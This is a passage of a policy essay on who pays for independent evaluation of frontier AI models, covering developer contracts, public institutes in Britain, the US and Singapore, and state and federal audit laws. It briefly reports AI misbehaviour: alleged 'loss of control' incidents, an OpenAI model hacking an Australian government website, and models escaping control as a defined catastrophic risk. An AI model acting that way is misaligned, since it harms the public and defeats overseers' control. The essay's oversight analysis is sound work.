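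Investors could matter even more. Reuters describes both companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock listings. If outside evaluation raised the value of a $1tn company by 0.1%, its owners would gain $1bn, as much as Anthropic expects to spend over five years. But a listing also makes bad news unusually expensive, so a developer about to sell shares has equally strong reasons to invite an evaluator in and to want to read the report first. This fits the negotiations Reuters described.

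Developers may also hope to show lawmakers that compulsory inspections are unnecessary. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Despite the suggestive timing, the lawsuit can't explain the agreements, because OpenAI had been negotiating them for some time and Transluce had announced its own three days earlier. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. It might have said this whether it felt forced or had wanted the assessments all along.

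Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the same day, which is the clearest sign of rivalry. Once one leading developer has promised to let outsiders in, another that refuses appears to have something to hide. This pressure could raise standards across the industry, but it applies to what outsiders can easily see. Suppose that announcing embedded evaluators wins a developer $30m of business, and that restricted access costs it $10m while full access costs $50m, mostly through the risk of leaks. If customers can't tell the two apart, the developer gains $20m from restricted access and loses $20m from full access. If customers could compare the terms and full access won $80m of business, the developer would gain $30m from full access and still only $20m from restricted access.

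OpenAI's agreements resemble the case in which customers can't tell. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" drew wide attention, but an outsider has to read several announcements to learn who may speak to which employees. Former OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni, quoted by Zvi, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why the auditors needed to do this, given Altman's pledge, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

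### Investors and suppliers respond

Demand from developers has made evaluation attractive to companies that want a profit. Vals AI, a start-up that benchmarks AI models, has raised $40m. Accenture expects to invest at least $1bn of its own, and the contract lets it work for other developers, so it could sell them services that use the methods and staff it builds up at Anthropic. Unlike donors to METR and AVERI, Accenture is paying part of the cost of founding a new industry because it expects to earn fees.

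Goodfire was worth $1.25bn in February, and a senior OpenAI manager later raised the possibility of buying it for more than $5bn. Goodfire decided not to sell. Its managers thought that staying independent and having several developers as customers could be worth more in the long run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of The Information's reporting, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, rivals would have had good reason to stop letting its staff study their models.

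A commercial evaluator can therefore profit from serving the whole industry, but it would have very few customers for its most sensitive work. An evaluator that earned equal fees from five frontier developers would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left. Accenture is large enough to survive such a loss, but it would also be risking its much larger business of helping companies use the models. Goodfire's managers now know that one of their customers might pay billions for the company, so an unwelcome report about that customer could cost them the sale.

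### Why separate contracts do not add up to a shared body

Private contracts largely avoid the free-riding problem because whoever commissions an evaluation gets most of the benefit. Anthropic gets the detailed findings on its own models, whatever its rivals spend. This helps explain why a developer might spend $200m a year on evaluation capacity while contributing perhaps $500,000 to the Frontier Model Forum. The public also needs things that individual developers' contracts don't reliably provide, such as comparable results and warnings about dangers that several developers share.

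Evaluations can't be compared when evaluators see different things. One developer might let its evaluator read a year of monitoring records, in which the evaluator finds 12 serious incidents, while another developer provides a single month, in which its evaluator finds one. Both average one incident a month, but the more open developer looks 12 times worse. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI dictating different terms, time and access to each of its assessors. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support the point.

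Some variation is sensible, because Goodfire needs to look inside a model and Transluce needs to look at OpenAI's tests. A common body could still set minimum terms for all of them, covering which records a developer must keep, what evaluators can always ask for, and when they may publish. This would also reduce negotiation. Five developers contracting separately with four evaluators would need 20 contracts, whereas common terms would need only nine signatures, plus a short agreement on the scope of each job.

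More importantly, a shared body with a lasting right of access could report something embarrassing about a developer and still return a few months later. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and each will then need OpenAI's agreement to continue. A shared body could also notice the same fault at several developers when each had dismissed it as a peculiarity of its own training.

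The present contracts could develop into something closer to a shared evaluation body. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects frontier developers to use several evaluators at once. If the same few evaluators served every developer, they could press each one for similar terms, much as customers come to expect similar contracts from a profession.

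But developers are considering restrictions that would make this harder. Reuters reported a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods in its protocols. If such rules apply only to individuals, a large evaluator can assign a separate team to each developer, at some extra cost, but rules that apply to whole organisations would rule out a shared evaluator altogether. Another proposal would have a developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, which might protect secrets but would probably discourage other employees from speaking freely.

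The developers' concern about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could help a rival enormously just by mentioning that a certain method works. A shared body that held confidential material from every leading developer would also be an attractive target for spies. With separate contracts, a leak at one evaluator would expose less. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A single shared body would also concentrate control in this way.

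Keeping control also has advantages that have less to do with security. A developer with its own contracts can choose an evaluator whose methods it likes, direct it towards one training run and delay a broader assessment until after a stock listing. It can also end a contract quietly by not renewing it. Paying the same money into a pool, as Anthropic says should eventually happen, would take away some of its control only if someone else also chose the evaluators and set the scope of their work. Anthropic could sincerely support pooled funding and still find it much harder to accept someone else making those choices.

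## Governments that pay for evaluation: Britain, the United States and Singapore

A government can pay for evaluation without asking developers to contribute, which avoids much of the negotiation over who pays. Britain and the United States have founded public institutes that test frontier models with public money. Singapore has founded a non-profit, open to companies as members, that mostly helps businesses test the products they build on other companies' models. Developers take part voluntarily in all three countries.

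### What taxes fix

Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66m, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, or a little under £1 per person. A Briton who paid nothing would benefit from the institute as much as anyone else, but taxation prevents such free riding within Britain because taxpayers can't opt out.

Government funding doesn't end free riding between countries. Suppose a year of testing costs £66m and prevents £100m of harm in Britain and £50m in each of five other countries. Britain gains £34m by paying for it alone, while the other five gain £250m and pay nothing. Doubling the programme might prevent another £40m of harm in Britain and £20m in each of the others. The six countries would gain £140m for another £66m, but a government that counted only British interests would refuse, because Britain's share is £40m. Olson's large member also stops paying too early,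 because it counts only its own share of the benefit.

National institutes can reduce this problem by sharing work. A government may also pay for evaluation because its own country keeps some of the benefits, such as officials who understand the technology, influence over other countries' rules, or a new industry.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

A Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a Labour government renamed it in February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would now concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Britain had the largest government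 team in the world dedicated to understanding AI's capabilities and risks (the department's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

Mint reports that the institute received £240m from the government in 2025. In October 2026 the finance minister promised another £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement didn't specify the period the money covers, so it's unclear how much the yearly budget will rise.

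Ministers justify the spending mainly as a security measure. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* sets the October money against several incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A government that tests models itself can warn its own hospitals and power companies of a danger without waiting for a developer to report it.

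The economic argument, which Kyle made in Munich, is that businesses will use AI only if they trust it. HM Treasury adds that managing the risks gives investors the confidence to build in Britain. This is plausible, but neither estimated how much more AI anyone would buy or build because of the institute. British tests could also benefit French and Canadian businesses by helping them trust the same models.

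Britain may also gain influence. techUK, which represents British technology companies, asked for more public money for the institute before the October budget. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the institute one of the country's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said that Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. Both comments come from an industry that would like others to pay for good testing, but they suggest that companies take the institute seriously.

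The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also hopes Britain can use the institute's expertise and the country's history of chip design to develop new ways of verifying AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A verification industry would create jobs in Britain, a benefit other countries couldn't get for free, but so far it is mostly an ambition.

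The institute's weakness is that it sees unreleased models only under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said that Anthropic had not let any organisation outside the United States use its model Mythos 5.1.

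Infosecurity Magazine describes this as an American block on all foreign testers, but ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. On 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government and developers, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

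Britain can therefore fund the best government evaluators in the world and still need a foreign government's permission for their most important work. The episode also suggests that early access can become a benefit that only some countries get. If the US government can reserve it for American testers, other governments have to offer something in return.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

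The American institute also began as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release, and that November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

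The Trump administration seems to have changed the reasons for testing AI models more than the testing itself. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. Its stated purposes now include understanding "the state of international AI competition", and it is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. But it has kept testing models, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

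The federal government also benefits from evaluation as a customer. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes how CAISI is helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, assess AI tools before and after agencies start using them. Better buying decisions would justify some spending on evaluation even if nobody outside government saw the results.

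Congress has spent very little on CAISI, which received $10m in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute's budget is eight or nine times CAISI's, and METR received donation pledges worth seven times CAISI's annual funding in six months of 2026.

In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20m a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100m. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) indicates that the bill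 would only authorise the $20m. Even that amount would not be certain, because Congress normally provides the money through a separate spending law.

### Handing the tests to Scale AI

In February 2025 the American institute tried a cheaper arrangement, authorising an outside company to assess models on its behalf. It chose Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, as the first such evaluator, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would jointly write tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could have their models tested once and, if they wished, send the results to safety institutes in several countries.

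Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and probably still wouldn't meet demand. The American institute, with $10m a year, could hardly have tested every small developer's model itself. The arrangement also let a public body influence the standard without employing everyone who applied it. But it gave developers no legal reason to take part, unlike the schemes that would license private verifiers.

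A developer could also keep a bad result from the government, since sharing was optional. If ten companies took the tests and only the six with good results shared them, officials would think the industry had done better than it had.

Scale had a commercial interest in pleasing the developers who bought its data, much as Accenture has in pleasing Anthropic. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Meta's competitors would now have good reason not to give Scale their unreleased models. Public criteria make it harder for a private tester to invent a lenient test, but the tester can still have conflicts of interest.

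### Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. IMDA wholly owns the non-profit, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. It began with seven Premier members: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI business owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 60 General members joined at the start, including Meta and Singapore Airlines, according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

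The charter of the AI Verify Foundation gives the two tiers very different powers.

| | Premier member | General member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use the testing software for free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can advertise its membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appoints a voting member of the governing committee | Yes | No | No |
| Votes on changes to the charter | Yes | No | No |

The charter leaves other terms to each company's contract, and the fees do not appear to be public, so it is impossible to tell how the companies and IMDA split the bill. By late 2026 the foundation had nine Premier members, including Amazon's cloud business, Dell and the testing company Resaro. IMDA has only one of the nine votes on the committee that guides the foundation's strategy and the development of its tools. But the companies are members only by contract and have no rights over the foundation under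 company law, so IMDA keeps legal control.

Anyone can use the software or build it into a commercial product, so members pay mainly for influence and reputation. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say*, the identity company Affinidi writes that joining lets it help shape testing standards, and the consultancy Avanade hopes for goodwill from customers. Several Premier members may also have wanted good relations with the government. For example, Google's comment in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* came from its regional vice president for government affairs. These statements are promotional, but companies have little reason to invent commercial motives in them.

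The foundation's tools are meant more for testing finished applications than for finding out whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. One of them, Project Moonshot, can test what a chatbot knows about local life. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. A large American developer gains little from writing such questions, because few of its customers live in Singapore. Singapore may therefore have to write its own tests if it wants them to cover local food, languages and customs.

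In 2026 the foundation also began accrediting companies that test AI. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the scheme among three new safety measures announced in October. The foundation checks a testing company's technical competence, finances, standing and readiness to do the work, and its approval lasts 12 months. Applicants pay nothing, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), so the foundation doesn't lose a fee when it rejects an applicant.

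Seven testing companies had expressed interest by May. Of these, only Resaro has a vote on the governing committee, because it is a Premier member. The foundation would be wise to keep the committee out of accreditation decisions, though Resaro's vote is not evidence of favouritism.

Singapore has several reasons to prefer this form to a large public laboratory. It has no leading frontier developer to inspect, and foreign developers could probably leave its small market without much loss if the government made heavy demands. At the launch, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said government couldn't do the work alone and needed the private sector's expertise. She also wanted Singapore to be "an outstanding place for talent, ideas and experimentation" (Chia, 2023, *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*). IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators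 to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026) describes Singapore's aim as becoming a trusted hub for developing, testing and deploying AI.

For a country with that aim, foreign free riders are useful. A Singaporean company's good test result can impress a buyer in Jakarta or Frankfurt only if the buyer recognises the test. Every foreign company that uses the free software makes that recognition more likely, and giving Google and Microsoft a say in its development may encourage them to accept it. Singapore can then earn money from the testing business. The foundation is working on a subsidy for companies' testing fees, which will depend partly on whether the testing takes place in Singapore.

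This approach gives companies a lot of influence over the tests. That may be tolerable when the tests check whether a bank's chatbot gives accurate answers, because the bank loses customers if the tests are poor. It would be much riskier if the foundation began to judge whether Google's or Microsoft's own models were safe to release.

### Why developers cooperate without a law

Developers pay no fee for government testing because taxpayers pay the evaluators, though developers do give up staff time and accept some risk of a leak. In the earlier example of five developers, each needed a private benefit worth $6m before it would contribute $10m. Without a fee, even a modest benefit can be enough to justify taking part.

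Some benefits of government evaluation are hard to get elsewhere. Even a developer that hires biologists can't easily find out how close its model's answers come to a government's secret weapons research. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and a task force brings in national-security specialists from other agencies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what an attacker who defeated the safeguards might get.

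A government's findings may also be more credible than those of a consultant the developer pays. A single test that several agencies accept saves the developer from repeating similar work for each, which is one reason to want a central contact such as CAISI. Under Scale's plan, sharing results among national institutes could save developers the same repetition across borders.

Developers also have political reasons to cooperate with government evaluators. The federal government buys AI and can regulate companies that refuse to cooperate, so even a polite request from one of its agencies puts more pressure on a developer than a request from METR. xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, signed with CAISI in May. It may have had other reasons, but its choice suggests that a government can bring in developers that won't join a group run by their rivals.

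If no law requires access, however, a developer can withhold a particular model from a government, just as it can from an evaluator funded by donors.

### Which tests need a public body

Governments don't have to write every test themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a two-step method for choosing who writes a test, and applies it to three examples. A government first identifies which organisations could write the test, given the expertise, secret information, money and model access it requires. It then chooses the most suitable of these, considering speed and independence.

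| What the test measures | What writing it requires | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with testers examining and altering its internals | Possibly classified information, and deep access to the model | A public institute |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons using unclassified information | Rare expertise, but few secrets and no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |
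| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, judged only by its responses | Expertise that exists inside and outside government, and ordinary access | The same mixture |

All three dangers could harm many people who never bought the product, so a mistaken test would have serious consequences. The first differs from the others because few outsiders could write a test for it. For the other two, Thurnherr and colleagues would rather have several groups try different approaches, because nobody yet knows which works best. An urgent danger with no existing test may also justify using whoever can write one fastest.

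Independence matters less when a government can easily check the test. An official can ask outside programmers whether a developer's 500 coding questions are any good, but may have to trust the developer about a method for detecting deception that works only on its own model. By this standard, mathematics and coding were sensible subjects to share with Scale.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could also negotiate access to models for outside evaluators, who would then depend less on each developer's goodwill. The group includes people from the British institute and Apollo Research, both of which could benefit, but the suggestion addresses a problem that donations can't solve.

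### Money, pay and politics

Tax funding shifts the cost of testing from the companies that profit from AI to taxpayers. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers arguably ought to bear most of this cost, since they stand to gain the most. A government could charge developers a compulsory levy and still choose the evaluators itself. None of these three countries funds its frontier testing this way, perhaps because fewer developers would join a voluntary scheme if they had to pay for it.

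Public budgets can also fall. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if everyone relied on it and a government then cut its funding. Britain provided the extra £120m after months of alarming incidents, and could be tempted to cut the institute's budget after a few quiet years. CAISI has a milder version of the problem, since its budget stayed the same while the models and its list of agreements grew. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend using public money to build up several independent evaluators with different sources of funding, though in the short term this competes with the institute's needs.

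Pay is a harder problem because a bigger budget doesn't automatically solve it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the specialists CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. At METR's highest advertised salary, CAISI's entire budget would pay about 20 people and leave nothing for computing. Few civil services could offer that salary, whatever their budget. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", which would bring in recent knowledge of how developers work, but someone who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it.

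Politicians also decide what public evaluators study. Both institutes survived a change of governing party, but both lost the word "safety" from their names. Kyle insisted that the British institute's work wouldn't change, and its scientists may have noticed little difference. But the institute, the best-funded public evaluator, would not be concentrating on biased hiring software. In the United States, a president who can redirect CAISI towards competition with China could also use it to help a favoured company. The House bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but might not prevent this.

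Governments want investment from AI companies as well as accurate information about their models. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered up to £200m in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory. The credits are not for the institute, but the government that funds it would not want to lose them. OpenAI has committed more than S$300m to Singapore, and IMDA has a partnership with Microsoft on frontier AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026).

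Most leading AI developers are American, and their success brings the United States tax revenue, jobs and military advantages. The US government therefore has the strongest interest in protecting them, but also the most power to make them cooperate. Britain has less to lose from an unflattering report on an American model, so its institute is a more impartial judge, but it can't make the developer give it access to the next model.

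## Laws that create paying customers for private verifiers

A legislature can make developers pay for evaluations and give evaluators a right of access, which funding from donors or the British government cannot secure. It can fine developers that skip an evaluation or reward those that get one, usually with some protection in court. Illinois has chosen to require evaluations, while Connecticut is trying a reward. California has written rules for auditors but requires few companies to hire one.

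### The yearly audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act requires a yearly outside audit, which Dougherty (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the United States. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year.

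The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois won't license auditors, but they must have shown competence and have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor after a bad report. It is unclear whether a "financial interest" would include a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

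The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may make it work on the premises and restrict its notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors reported to the regulator themselves.

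The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. The Illinois General Assembly listed the subjects a framework must cover but set no minimum level of safety, so a developer with lax rules could pass by following them. The audit will still fill a gap for OpenAI, because none of its agreements with its four assessors covers whether the company keeps its own commitments.

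The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, which could be less than the price of a thorough audit. A developer that openly refused would probably lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine. Leaving the market would cost even more, because Illinois modelled its act on laws in California and New York, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

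### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further. Republican Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to double CAISI's budget, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with support from both parties. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

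The bill has two main tiers. A developer that has spent at least $1bn on AI over three years, with revenue above $50m in that time, would need a yearly audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. The few developers that have spent at least $10bn, with revenue above $5bn, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department.

An IVO would check that a developer follows its own rules and judge whether those rules and the developer's safeguards are good enough to control catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escapes control.

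| | Illinois auditor | Federal IVO, if the bill passes | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, the very largest | No |
| Who selects it? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays it? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves it? | Nobody | The Commerce Department | A state agency |
| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The department and the developer, at the same time | The law sets no rule |

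Sending the report to both at once would prevent the developer from influencing the wording first, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. The public would still get a redacted version, but officials could challenge excessive redactions. An IVO that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

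The right of access is also much stronger than anything evaluators have now. The IVO could ask for unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1m a day. An evaluator with that right has less reason to fear that an unwelcome finding will end its access. But it could still lose the client, because the bill's section on verifiers doesn't stop a developer from moving to another licensed IVO.

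### Which comes first, the customer or the verifier

A legal duty to hire a verifier makes founding one less risky, but the details decide by how much.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department first licensed one with room for a client. Congress can hardly order companies to hire a verifier that doesn't exist, so the founder of the first IVO would have to recruit staff, develop methods and win a licence before any developer had to buy from it. If that cost $15m, and staff then cost $1m a month during the year's wait, the IVO could have spent $27m before its first compulsory client arrived. Developers that disliked the law would also have good reason not to help anyone get that first licence.

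Such large clients would probably still attract investors. If seven developers each paid $20m, the market would be worth $140m a year. Accenture already expects to invest $1bn over five years without any law. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

Illinois instead chose a fixed date, January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Auditors can plan for that date with some confidence, but if good ones are scarce by then, developers will have to hire mediocre ones.

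The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) excuses developers in that situation. Companies that sign this voluntary code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, they promise to run their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They choose the evaluators, who need no licence. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable for a young profession, but it means a shortage of evaluators reduces the demand that might have attracted more of them.

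A founder also has to worry that the law will change. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the federal bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties for catastrophic risks, and names the Illinois act as one of the laws the bill would preempt. An auditor that had prepared for Illinois would lose little, because the federal audit is so similar. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law that is at least as strict. The auditor would lose its market only if Congress overrode the states without requiring audits itself.

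Technical progress could shrink the market too. Both texts apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models below the threshold, a new company could reach the frontier without needing a verifier.

### California passed the bill without the shield

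The first version of California's SB 813 was the clearest attempt to reward AI developers with legal protection for having their models verified. Under that version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

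Legislators later removed that presumption, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to write criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. No developer has to use one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it underwent an audit to the state's standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

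Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From January 2029, only auditors registered with the state will be allowed to sell audits that companies need to comply with California law. Under the law's independence rules, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. These rules close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1.

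On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to meet some of these deadlines about a year early. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier developers.

For now, California has no general requirement for AI audits. Its main law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 does not require developers to use IVOs, and AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors has not yet taken effect. However, SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If those audits fall under AB 1405, as its definition suggests, chatbot companies could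 become the first customers legally required to use registered auditors.

OpenAI supported both auditing laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Supporting the laws committed OpenAI to little, since neither requires it to hire an auditor. But OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, so it didn't simply prefer voluntary rules.

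### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will test the reward on a small scale. Its governor signed SB 5 on 14 May 2026, and the pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an auditing firm. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five outside verifiers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) says they would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says a certificate would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

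The Senate amendment that created the pilot also removed a separate "safe harbor" programme from the bill. Legislators in both Connecticut and California were evidently more willing to approve verifiers than to promise strong protection to the verifiers' clients.

SB 5 also regulates hiring software and companion chatbots, so the pilot's customers may be mostly employers and app makers. A public policy institute will evaluate the results, which doesn't happen with most certification schemes. But participation is voluntary, and careful companies may be the most likely to volunteer. If certified companies break fewer rules, the evaluators will have to work out whether certification made them more careful or they already were.

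### What protection in court is worth

Legal protection is a selective benefit, because a state can limit it to companies that hold a certificate. Unlike a label, it is valuable even if customers haven't heard of the certifier. Its value depends on how often people sue the company, how much they claim and how much the certificate improves the company's chances in court.

Suppose a large developer faces $1bn of claims a year and a small firm faces $1m. Without a certificate, each would lose 40% of the money claimed. A certificate that creates a presumption of reasonable care would cut this to 25%, while one that counts only as relevant evidence would cut it to 38%.

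| | Large developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without a certificate | $400m | $400,000 |
| Saving from a presumption of care | $150m | $150,000 |
| Saving from relevant evidence | $20m | $20,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $10m | $100,000 |

With the presumption, both companies buy an audit. If the audit counts only as relevant evidence, the large developer still gains $10m by buying one, but the small firm would lose $80,000 and so doesn't. The small firm's claims are a thousandth of the large developer's, but its audit costs a hundredth as much, because even a simple system takes some time to examine. Weak protection may therefore lead only the largest companies to buy audits.

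Even the $20m is probably too high for a law like California's. A company accused of negligence can usually show the court what precautions it took, including an audit by someone the state hasn't designated. The law adds only the extra weight a judge or jury gives to the official standard, which could be close to nothing.

Small firms and frontier developers may also have different reasons to pay for certification. A small firm with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however large the claim, so protection in court is worth less to it. But it may need a certificate to win customers who have never heard of it, as Fieldguide and Lovable did. Frontier developers have less trouble finding customers, so protection in court may be one of the few things a certifier can offer them.

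Protection from liability is worth least to a developer, relative to the harm, for the disasters that worry the public most, because the developer couldn't pay for most of the damage anyway.

Legal protection costs the legislature nothing, but it costs injured people money. In the example, the large developer's $150m comes from people who would otherwise have won their cases. The public could still benefit if verification prevented more than $150m of harm. If the verifier was lenient, the developer would have bought $150m of protection for $10m without changing its practices. A lenient auditor in Illinois would waste the developer's money and mislead the public, but a lenient certifier backed by a strong legal shield would also deprive victims of compensation.

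*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, proposes a "gold standard" seal that companies could volunteer to earn, and a state could add legal protection if it wanted more of them to take part. Offering only the seal would avoid shifting costs to victims, but buyers would have to learn to trust a seal they had never seen before.

### Regulatory markets

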